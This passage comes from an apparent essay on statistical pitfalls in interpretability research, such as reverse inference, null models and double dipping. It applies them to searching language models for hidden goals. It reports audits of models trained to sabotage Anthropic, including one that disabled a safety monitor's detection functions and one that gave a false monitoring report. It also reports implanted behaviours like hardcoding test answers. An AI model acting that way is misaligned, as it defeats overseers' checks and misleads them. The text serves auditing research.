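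They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 probably scored low by chance. Chance can't explain most of the 23, because even if every feature had a true sensitivity of 70%, only about two of the 1,347 would score that low.

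The new texts might have been bad imitations, so Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature to be indistinguishable from its activating examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating examples.

About 6% of the features with good labels were inactive on at least half of the texts that their labels should cover. The true share across the dictionary could well be higher, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude features that were rarely active or that needed a longer passage to activate. In a search for a goal, an inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the concept in its label is absent. If a feature labelled "deception" is inactive throughout a conversation, the model may still be deceiving the user.

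### Confirmation bias and reverse inference

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, and to read unclear evidence as supporting it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that inspecting visualisations by eye is "dangerously prone to experimenter bias" and adds to the researcher's degrees of freedom. People are especially quick to see intentions. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) gives the example of Braitenberg vehicles, which follow very simple rules but seem to observers to act out of fear, aggression or love. Somebody looking for a goal already has such descriptions in mind before seeing any examples.

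*Reverse inference* is an error of a different kind. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, describes it as a habit in brain-imaging papers:

1. In this study, area Z was active during a task.
2. In other studies, area Z was active when people used mental process X.
3. Therefore, people used process X during this task.

Activity in a brain area doesn't prove that a particular mental process is occurring, because other processes may activate the same area. For example, many papers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of "cognitive conflict". *When fixing problems kills personal development* (2023) recounts later work showing that physical or mental effort activates this area without any conflict.

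Poldrack thinks reverse inference can provide some evidence, and how strong it is depends on how selective the brain area is and how likely the mental process was to begin with. He tested the inference from activity in Broca's area, a region associated with language, to language processing. In a database of published studies, the area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that didn't (8.5%). Activity there multiplies the odds of language processing by about 2.3. Someone who initially thought language processing was 50% likely should raise that to 69%, which Poldrack calls a relatively weak increase.

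The same reasoning applies to features. Suppose a feature labelled "deception" is active in 60% of the conversations in which a model deceives the user and in 5% of the others. Finding the feature active multiplies the odds of deception by 12, which is strong evidence by the convention Poldrack cites. But if the model deceives users in 1% of conversations, a conversation in which the feature is active has only an 11% chance of containing deception. Because of the label, a researcher may assume that all such conversations contain it.

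Poldrack found it hard to estimate how selective a brain area is. Interpretability researchers can estimate a feature's selectivity more easily, by running the network on thousands of texts and counting how often the feature activates on each kind of text.

Confirmation bias and reverse inference can occur separately. A researcher with no expectations can still make a reverse inference by reading an active feature's label and concluding that the model is deceiving someone. Another researcher can know exactly how selective a feature is and still notice only the conversations that support her theory. Hiding the theory from the person who reads the examples helps with confirmation bias but not with reverse inference. To address reverse inference, researchers need to count how often the feature is active when the process its label names is absent.

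Expectation also has a legitimate place in Poldrack's calculation, as the starting probability. A researcher who has already seen a model flatter its users is right to start with higher odds that a feature concerns flattery. It is a mistake to count that expectation twice by also reading ambiguous examples as further evidence of flattery.

### One feature with three names

Suppose an SAE feature in a chatbot is most active on messages like "Thank you so much for getting in touch! I'm terribly sorry about the delay, and I do hope this puts things right." A researcher who worries that the chatbot wants to please its users calls the feature "seeks approval". A linguist calls it "polite register", and someone who knows where the training data came from calls it "customer service text".

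All three labels fit the top examples and none fits an ordinary random text, so all three would do equally well on a test like EleutherAI's. The examples also don't change the labels' relative odds. If the researcher ends up more confident in "seeks approval" than in the others, the difference comes from what she already expected.

To separate the readings, she needs texts on which they disagree.

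| Text | "Seeks approval" | "Polite register" | "Customer service text" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effusive apology from a helpdesk | Active | Active | Active |
| A curt message that agrees with a boss's obvious mistake | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A diplomat's courteous letter rejecting a proposal | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A parcel company's blunt notice that the refund period is over | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

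The result may fit none of the columns. If the feature is active on the diplomat's letter and the parcel notice, it may respond to formal correspondence, an interpretation nobody suggested. If it is active only on the helpdesk's apology, it may respond only when all three properties are present.

Suppose the feature is active on the curt message and inactive on the other two. That supports "seeks approval" as a description of texts, including texts other people wrote, but it doesn't show that the chatbot itself seeks approval. A chatbot with that goal should adapt to the user, being warm with one who enjoys encouragement and blunt with one who says praise annoys him and asks for a list of faults. If the feature only made the chatbot's language polite, the chatbot would be polite to both. A researcher could therefore test for the goal by checking whether the feature drives both the warm answer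 to the first user and the blunt answer to the second.

### When a language model does the investigating

Language models can also carry out the whole investigation. In 2025 Anthropic described an investigator agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and tested it on the task that Marks and colleagues had given their human teams, which was to find a model's hidden goal.

Under realistic conditions, the agent solved the game in 13% of runs. Anthropic reports that the agent struggled with "fixating on early hypotheses". Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so the results may not carry over to other models.

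A single run found the hidden goal 13% of the time. If the runs were independent, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of four found it, and a 75% chance with ten. Pooling many runs succeeded only 42% of the time. Either the runs tended to settle on the same wrong ideas, or the step that combined them didn't always pick out the right answer, which is hard to do when most of the reports miss the goal.

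AuditBench is Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of 56 models with implanted behaviours. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the implanted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write varied prompts for the target, raised this to 58.0%.

Some tools made the results worse by directing investigators towards the wrong problem. In one set-up, investigators could read summaries of test conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program whose default scenarios mostly give the target a chance to commit serious sabotage. Investigators that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions of their own. Half of these investigators used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators without Petri almost never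 raised. Their overall success rate fell to 30.9%. They more often found that the target deferred to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but less often found its strong concern for animal welfare (37 of 64, down from 60).

Another tool steered the target towards honesty, using a direction computed from pairs of honest and dishonest responses. The steered models often falsely confessed to misalignment, the investigator followed up these confessions, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. This comes close to an experiment on expectation, since the target models and the investigator stayed the same and only the suggestions changed.

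In other runs the investigator had the right evidence but misinterpreted it. One model was trained to become increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm, but investigators read it as sycophancy, a much more familiar fault in chatbots. Another model was trained to cheat on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to tests. SAE features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but investigators asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating.

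Expectations can also help. For one group of models trained to oppose AI regulation, investigators identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led investigators to ask about AI policy. Sheshadri and colleagues note that checking a hypothesis is easy compared with generating the right one from a large space of possibilities. Investigators need some expectation to choose their questions, but they shouldn't rely on it to interpret the answers.

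### Ten guesses at one answer

At the end of each AuditBench run, the investigator narrows its findings to at most ten guesses. The run counts as a success if a language model judges that any of them matches the implanted behaviour, so wrong guesses are not penalized.

Suppose 100 runs with ordinary chat submit ten different guesses each, and every successful run has one match. The benchmark's success rate would be 35.5%, but only about 36 of the 1,000 guesses would be right, so over 96% would be false discoveries. The real share of false discoveries could be lower, because runs may submit fewer than ten guesses or repeat themselves. Some unmatched guesses may also be true, because Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks that the base model already had.

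The scoring also doesn't account for which guess the investigator thought most likely. A developer who receives ten guesses has to investigate all of them, or choose among them without help from the score. Because all 56 models have an implanted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. The investigator is told to identify the implanted behaviour, so it starts by assuming there is one.

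The rule is so lenient that an investigator picking ten behaviours at random from the list of 14 would succeed in 71% of runs without looking at the model, which is more than the best tool achieved. As far as the paper describes, the real investigator has no such list, so its successes do reflect evidence.

Sheshadri and colleagues built the benchmark to compare tools. The rule is reasonable for that purpose, since missing a behaviour is a serious failure and a human can discard bad guesses. But it understates the harm a misleading tool does, because a false lead lowers the score only when it uses up effort the investigator needed to find the real behaviour. An investigator who finds the behaviour and also makes nine false accusations gets the same score as one who makes none.

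### Safeguards for labelling

Under *blind labelling*, the person or model that names a feature doesn't know what the researcher suspects or why she picked the feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues hid the source of each set of sentences from their readers, apart from the dataset it came from. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They gave a human auditor five models without saying which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, so the auditor could wrongly flag a benign model as well as miss a saboteur.

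A researcher can easily blind a language model labeller by leaving her suspicion out of the prompt and starting a new conversation for each feature. The model learned from human writing, so even when blinded it may favour familiar explanations, as AuditBench's investigators did with sycophancy. And if it labels a feature "deception", the researcher can still make the reverse inference herself.

A researcher can test how readily a labeller finds goals by adding decoy features. Suppose she mixes 40 features from her search with 20 picked at random from the same dictionary, and the labeller doesn't know which are which. If the labeller calls 10 of the 40 and 5 of the 20 goal-like, the rate is 25% for both, and the search has done no better than a random choice. If the labeller calls 10 of the 40 and none of the 20 goal-like, the search has probably found something, because there is only about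 a 1% chance that all ten would fall among the 40 by luck. That result would show that the ten look more like goals than random features do, but not that they are goals.

Researchers learn little from decoys that are too easy to rule out. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) criticises a common test of whether people understand a unit in an image model. Participants see images that activate the unit strongly and others that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates it. In one trial, the weak images make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, so people can choose correctly without knowing what it does detect. The paper adds a control that replaces the strong images with uninformative ones. If the test measured only understanding, people should then score 50%. For text, EleutherAI suggests taking counterexamples from the features whose directions are most similar,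 which would show whether a label is precise enough to distinguish a feature from similar ones.

The researcher can also have the labeller propose several *rival labels* for each feature, then test them on texts for which they make different predictions. At EleutherAI's prices, labelling and scoring a feature costs less than a tenth of a cent, so three labels for each would still be cheap. But the test can't find the right label unless someone proposes it. If nobody proposes "formal correspondence", the test will pick the best of the three wrong labels.

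Finally, the researcher can preregister a label by writing down, before she tests it, which texts should activate the feature and which shouldn't. This works better if someone else writes the texts. A researcher who believes the feature means "seeks approval" may write examples that are also polite and apologetic, because that is how she imagines approval-seeking, and her test then won't distinguish approval-seeking from politeness or apology.

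There seems to be no published experiment that measures how much interpretability researchers' own expectations change the labels they choose. *HIVE* (2021) reports "confirmation bias" among people who were shown a model's predictions with explanations and tended to believe the predictions even when they were wrong. But those people were users judging whether a model was right, and their error looks more like trusting the model too much than defending a theory of their own. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how often researchers see patterns in random sentences, but not whether they see the patterns they were hoping for.

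The missing experiment would be simple to run. Two groups of researchers would label the same 30 ambiguous features, but only one group would hear beforehand that users had complained about the model's flattery. If that group used labels like "seeks approval" much more often, the difference would measure how much the researchers' expectations affected their labels.

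## What the same search finds in a model without the goal

A blind labeller can still give a goal-like name to a feature that would turn up in any network. To check for this, a researcher can run the same search on a *null model*, a network known to lack the goal. For the mouse that runs to the corner, a good null model is a mouse trained in the same mazes with the cheese in random places. If the search finds a "corner feature" in that mouse too, the feature probably has more to do with getting around a maze than with wanting the corner.

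### Tiny p-values from tiny effects

Suppose a feature matches the mouse's destination in 50.5% of mazes, where chance would give 50%. Over 200 mazes, the difference would be too small to notice. But a researcher can generate millions of mazes, and after about 220,000 the feature would typically pass even the Bonferroni threshold for 32,768 features. After a million, its p-value would be below 10⁻²². Correcting for multiple tests won't remove it, because the association is real, even though it is nearly useless for predicting where the mouse will go.

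The null hypothesis is almost never exactly true here, because everything inside the network depends on the same maze. With enough inputs, the p-value mostly reflects how many inputs the researcher ran.

With a null model, she can instead test whether the relation is stronger than in a network without the goal. Suppose the best feature in the corner mouse predicts 90% of its turns towards the upper right. She then trains 20 mice with randomly placed cheese, and their best features predict between 84% and 91% of the same turns. The 90% is not unusual, since any mouse needs a feature like "wall ahead" to turn. Running more mazes won't change this, because she is comparing networks and has only 21.

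### What each comparison can rule out

Some comparisons serve the same purpose by changing the search instead of the network. The table lists the comparisons roughly from least to most demanding for someone who claims to have found a goal.

| Comparison | Question | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels: the same network, with its outcomes reassigned at random | Would the search find this much if features and behaviour were unrelated? | Real but trivial associations |
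| Random directions in the same network | Is this feature better than an arbitrary line through the activations? | Anything that an untrained network would also have |
| Random weights: the same architecture, untrained | Did training produce this, or are the inputs enough? | Every ordinary skill, such as navigation |
| The model before the suspect training | Did that stage of training change this? | Side effects of the stage |
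| A sibling trained the same way without the goal | Does this come with the goal? | Differences between any two training runs |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds other comparison models, such as one with a single block of layers randomised or a partly trained copy, and asks researchers to report which they chose. It also calls ruling out findings that a random network would produce "a low bar". A random network has no goals, but it also can't navigate, so the "wall ahead" feature would easily pass a comparison with it.

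### Sentiment in a network that has learned nothing

The film-review correlations in the paper's untrained BERT were the easy case, because a correction for the number of tests would probably remove them. In the harder cases, an effect is far above chance but no larger than a random network gives. The paper proposes a test for them:

1. Run the interpretability method on the trained network and compute a score $T_{\rm obs}$, such as a probe's accuracy.
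2. Make $B$ null networks, for example by redrawing all the weights at random, and run the same method on each to get scores $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
3. Count the null networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and compute

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\rm obs}\}}{B+1}$$

The 1 in the numerator makes the test valid for any number of null networks. With $B$ null networks, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 networks and 0.0099 for 100.

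The researchers trained a probe on each layer of BERT to predict whether a film review was positive, using 1,000 sentences, and did the same for 100 random copies. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random copies. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of numbers, so a probe can probably detect a word like "terrible". BERT may still represent sentiment. Its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers and might have been significant in a larger test.

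For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The paper warns that the other layers may still contain this information, since much of it is already in the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a network first converts each word into.

In a third experiment, probes were used to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The null networks kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the randomised layers this fell to about 38%, and the trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones. Comparing the final layers only with guessing would have credited them with a map that was mostly present in the embeddings. The advantage of the final trained layers was still about 25 times the spread among the null networks,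 so even here a very large test statistic accompanied a modest improvement.

These experiments used one probe per layer, but a search through 32,768 features needs a different score. The researcher can let $T$ be the score of the best feature in the whole dictionary. The search then has as many chances to find a high score in each null network as in the suspect, so 20 null networks are enough for a test at the 0.05 level. Testing every feature separately with a Bonferroni correction would require over 650,000 null networks.

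### Good labels for random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether automatic label scores can tell a trained language model from a random one. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One kept the trained embeddings, another randomised everything, and a third was the model before training. As a further control, they fed the trained model random noise in place of each word, redrawn each time the word appeared.

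A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the right words were marked in sample texts. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

Anthropic had run a similar check in 2023 and published it in its Transformer Circuits Thread. Its researchers took a one-layer language model, shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and trained an SAE on the result. Many of the features responded to a single word, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or computer code, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of them. They concluded that training had given the model a richer structure than the distribution of words in the data.

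Commenters in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* used the same observation to explain Heap and colleagues' result. One argued that SAEs trained on random networks still find features that activate on a single word, and that these are the easiest to label because the rule is simple to state and check. This commenter had also found a feature that tracks position in the text and expected no SAE trained on a random transformer to contain one, but still called the paper a valid contribution. Another commenter blamed the methods for evaluating SAEs and offered to bet that features from random networks are much worse.

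Heap and colleagues' data support this explanation. They measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different words. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it was usually lower and did not grow in the same way. The features therefore differed in kind, but the label scores did not reflect the difference.

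The problem may be smaller for game-playing agents, because a maze, for example, has no equivalent of words. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because its rare items, individual words, already have meanings, so a network that merely passes words along will seem to contain concepts. They also cite an earlier study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one.

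### Average scores and single features

If features from random networks get high label scores about as often as features from trained ones, a high label score is no evidence that training produced a particular feature. But this result about averages doesn't rule out that training produced it, because the feature may have other properties that random networks seldom produce.

Suppose a search returns a feature that is active whenever a user is about to end a conversation, whether the user writes "thanks, that's all" or "I should get to bed", so it can't be tied to one word. The researcher checks 1,000 features from a random-weight copy of the model and finds none that responds to such varied wording. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or about 98 such features in a dictionary of 32,768. Because she found her feature by searching the whole dictionary, she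 should also search the random-weight copy's whole dictionary and see which features rank highest.

If the same search finds nothing comparable in a model without the goal, she has good evidence that the feature comes from training, but not that the model wants to keep users talking.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Instead of randomising the language model, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. SAE's *encoder* computes how strongly each feature is active, and its *decoder* holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They made three baselines. One has a decoder that stays at its random starting values throughout training, and another has an encoder that does. In the third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction can move a little but must keep a cosine similarity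 of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

The table gives results for one type of SAE, with 73,728 features, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing column shows how accurately a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing scores 0.5. For the editing column, the researchers swap feature values between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

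| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing figure is for the frozen decoder and the editing figure is for the soft-frozen one, and neither baseline does as well on both tasks. Across three settings, two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three random seeds per SAE, so the non-significant results are weak evidence of no difference.

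The editing test also measures little outside layer 12. Its score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. In the other two settings, the fully trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and a baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.485.

At layer 12, where editing worked, only the soft-frozen decoder kept up, and it is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can move much closer to a useful direction during training than chance would put it. Raising the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95 still allows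 a similarity of 0.31 to another direction, and that version scored 0.68 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues are right that a soft-frozen feature is extremely unlikely to come within 0.8 of any given true direction, but editing may work without such a close match.

The frozen decoder is the more informative baseline for a search because its directions are random, yet its best feature for a concept identifies it almost as well as a trained SAE's best feature. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. A researcher who looks for the feature that best separates flattery from honest praise will therefore find a fairly good one even if the SAE has learned no meaningful directions. Training an SAE took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so training 20 null dictionaries would take about ten days.

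Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They generated 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, mixed about 20 of them into each artificial activation, and trained four types of SAE with dictionaries of exactly the right size. When some features were common and others rare, as in real models, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

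When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable. TopK had no such advantage on real activations, and the invented features were independent of one another, unlike real ones. The recovery rates may therefore be quite different in a language model. If real SAEs miss rare features in the same way, a goal that comes into play only in unusual situations might have no feature of its own, and the search would return the closest feature instead. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

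### An audit that included innocent models

In January 2026 Treutlein and colleagues applied the same idea to whole models. Their blind audit contained three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones, all derived from Claude Sonnet 4.5. One benign model, Sonnet 4.5 Internal, had extra training on Anthropic's internal knowledge. The researchers made the other four from it, so it serves as the model before the suspect training. The second benign model had further training on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. It is an approximate sibling of the sabotage models, since it also had further training but was not trained to sabotage.

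The researchers trained the three saboteurs on responses that a model wrote under instructions to sabotage Anthropic. For two of the saboteurs, the instructions were to do so subtly, and for the third, to do as much damage as possible. The researchers did not train any of the saboteurs to hide from an audit.

Petri, the automated auditing program, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. He had reason to doubt the benign models, since Sonnet 4.5 Internal had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. He found no other clear sabotage by the benign models, and said he would have followed up such red flags in a real audit.

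The automated auditor alone caught only the saboteur trained to do maximum damage. The two subtle saboteurs had average scores like those of the benign models, and the auditor's summary didn't flag them, although its notes on individual transcripts nearly always did. A few bad transcripts barely change an average. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts scored 9 and the rest scored 2, the average would still be below 2.1. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. In another, a model mentioned in its reasoning its "hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic.

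The result from average scores depends on the comparison model. The production version of Sonnet 4.5 scored much lower on misalignment than all five audited models, and Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if they had run the audit against it. But the two benign models also scored significantly higher than the production model, so a rule that flagged anything worse than production would have caught all three saboteurs and wrongly flagged both benign models. Comparison with the production model mainly picks up general erratic behaviour, which all five models shared. Only the most blatant saboteur stands out from the benign models.

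A better comparison than either benign model would have been one trained on the same prompts as the saboteurs, mostly coding tasks, but with honest answers. It would have shown how much of a saboteur's odd behaviour came from the sabotage training and how much from any further training on coding transcripts.

Two null models are also very few. By the formula from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a score that beats two null models has a p-value of 1/3 at best. With no false accusations in two chances, the false-accusation rate could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. The evidence against the saboteurs comes from what they did and wrote in individual transcripts. In separate tests on held-out tasks, the benign models never committed blatant sabotage, although a grader looking for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage found some in their work too.

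The auditor also knew he was looking for sabotage. If he had been looking for any hidden goal, many more behaviors in the benign models could have looked like evidence of one, and the audit doesn't show how well he would have done.

### When the comparison model may share the goal

Treutlein and colleagues knew which models were benign because they had trained them, but someone auditing an ordinary model doesn't know which models are benign. If she compares it with the previous version and the goal was already present there, the goal will look normal. Brown and Young's maze agents show how this could happen, since they kept values from a first stage of training through a second. Comparing an agent before and after the second stage would miss those values.

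Only an untrained network is certain to lack a learned goal, but it is also the least similar to the model being investigated. A model from partway through training, or from before training on conversations, is more similar but may already have the goal. A researcher can compare the model being investigated with several such networks, trained and untrained, and see when the feature or behaviour first appears. If a feature is absent from the untrained networks but present in every trained version, it may be an ordinary skill or a goal the model learned early, and finding out which requires a different kind of test.

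## Confirming a finding on data the search did not use

A researcher can search null models to learn how much her search finds when there is no goal. She may then have 20 features that beat every null model, some of them by luck. To separate the lucky ones from the real ones, she needs a *confirmation set* of data, environments or models that she kept out of the search and uses only to test its findings.

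### Selecting and testing on the same data

*Circular analysis*, or double dipping, means using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, explain that noise in the data affects which items a researcher selects, so the data for those items tend to contain noise that favors her hypothesis. If she tests the items on the same data, she counts that noise as evidence.

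In one study, researchers scanned the brains of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scans, the researchers picked the voxels that responded differently in any two conditions at p < 0.001. They then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the type of object and the judgment task with over 90% accuracy, but random numbers put through the same procedure gave equivalent results. The test was not independent because the researchers had already used the even-numbered runs to choose the voxels. When they chose voxels without the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% and remained significant.

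An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake if she used all her transcripts to pick the features that best separate flattering from honest replies, then trained a probe on half of the transcripts and tested it on the other half.

Correcting for the number of tests doesn't remove the bias that comes from selecting a finding and testing it on the same data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by comparing A with D, with the family-wise error rate held at 5%, then compared A with B inside it using the same data. At the 0.05 level, 20 of 100 simulations showed more activity in A than in B, when about five should have. The first comparison had favoured voxels in which noise happened to raise activity in A.

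Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 fMRI papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little information to judge. They don't conclude that all 57 papers were wrong, since a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular analysis.

Grouping can also be circular. In an example from *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a population of neurons shows no overall change after a manipulation, so the researchers group the neurons by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons then seem to have become more active. Noise alone can produce this, because a neuron whose activity measured low by chance will probably measure higher next time. The same problem would arise if someone grouped SAE features by their activity before a stage of training and then looked for changes after it.

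### What splitting the data costs

Suppose again that 10 of 32,768 features are real, and that each has an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.001 on the full data. One researcher tests every feature on all the data with a Bonferroni correction. Another searches half of the data, keeps the 20 features with the smallest p-values, and tests those on the other half. The table assumes normal noise and one-sided tests.

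| | All features, full data | Search half, confirm 20 on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a finding | 0.05/32,768 ≈ 0.0000015 | 0.05/20 = 0.0025 |
| Chance that a real feature reaches this test | 100% | 31% |
| Chance that it then passes | 23% | 49% |
| Overall chance of finding it | 23% | 15% |
| Real features found, on average | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The second researcher's threshold is 1,638 times looser, but she finds fewer real features. Each must outrank thousands of unrelated features to be among the 20 and then pass the second test, with only half the data each time. If the effects were 50% larger, testing everything would find 89% of the real features and splitting would find 72%. Carlson lists testing every feature without splitting the data as an advantage of his method.

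One reason to split the data anyway is that the correction over 32,768 features is valid only if that is the number of tests. If the researcher also tried several layers, reworded her prompts and dropped some features because they looked dull, nobody knows the right number. The test on the other half, corrected for 20 features, remains valid at the 0.05 level however she chose the 20. About 17 of them will be unrelated to the behaviour, and the chance that any of those 17 passes is about 4%.

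With a neural network, she often doesn't need to split her data, because she can search all of it and generate fresh inputs for confirmation. With four times as many fresh inputs as she searched, almost every real feature among her 20 would pass, and she would find about seven of the ten. When the test needs separate runs for each feature, as ablation does, testing 20 features on four times the inputs takes 0.24% as many runs as testing the whole dictionary of 32,768 features on the original inputs.

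### A discovery pipeline with a held-out test

HypotheSAEs is a method that Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built to find out what in a text predicts some outcome, such as which headlines get clicks. It works as follows:

1. Train an SAE on numerical representations of the texts.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from all the features and sets most weights to zero. Tighten it until 20 features remain.
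3. For each of these features, have a language model propose three labels from texts on which the feature is more and less active. Keep the label that best predicts which is which.
4. Have a language model mark which held-out texts fit each label. Test whether the labels predict the outcome there, in one regression with all 20 and a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

Movva and colleagues used this approach on headlines from the website Upworthy, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. For the headlines, they set aside 4,400 of about 14,200 examples for the final test. In each dataset, 15 of the 20 proposed labels were significant, for a total of 45 out of 60. Three other methods also proposed 60 labels each, of which 24, 23 and 20 were significant. If none of the 60 labels had any relation to the outcome, the expected number of significant labels would be 0.15.

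The 15 labels that failed may still be true. The regression includes all 20 labels at once, so a label can fail because it overlaps with another. When Movva and colleagues asked for 100 labels from the Congress speeches, only 33 were significant, and overlap is one likely reason.

The labels that passed are real but often weak predictors. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the significant headline labels each scored between 0.51 and 0.58. All 20 together scored 0.69.

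The SAE plays no part in step 4, so the held-out test checks the label as well as the association. This matters because a good feature can have a bad label. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the label can lose. Let $Z$ record whether the feature is active on a text and $\hat Z$ whether the text fits the label. Let $S$ be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the property, for outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

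$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision is the share of texts fitting the label that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. Suppose the feature shifts the outcome by 0.30, and the feature and the label each apply to 5% of texts. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the label must shift the outcome by at least 0.19. If they are both 0.7, the label might not shift it at all.

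### What to hold out for which claim

Fresh inputs test only one kind of claim. The table matches each claim to what the researcher should keep out of the search.

| Claim | What to hold out | What may still be wrong after a success |
|---|---|---|
| The feature and the behaviour are related | Fresh inputs | The relation may depend on a detail common to all the inputs |
| The feature tracks an aim | Environments of a different kind | Another aim may fit these environments too |
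| This training setup produces the goal | Networks retrained from new random starts | A slightly different setup may not produce it |
| The feature is more than an accident of the dictionary | A second SAE | The network may not use what the feature represents |
| The label is right | A second reader and new texts | A better label may exist |

Even for the first claim, a random split can fail. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's 300 sentences, GPT-2 small failed mostly when the object was "the keys". A random split would put about 22 of the 45 keys sentences in each half, so the "cryptographic keys" feature would predict failure in both. Putting all the sentences about any one object in the same half would confine the keys sentences to one half. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for brain scans, assigning whole runs to one half or the other because readings taken close together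 resemble one another.

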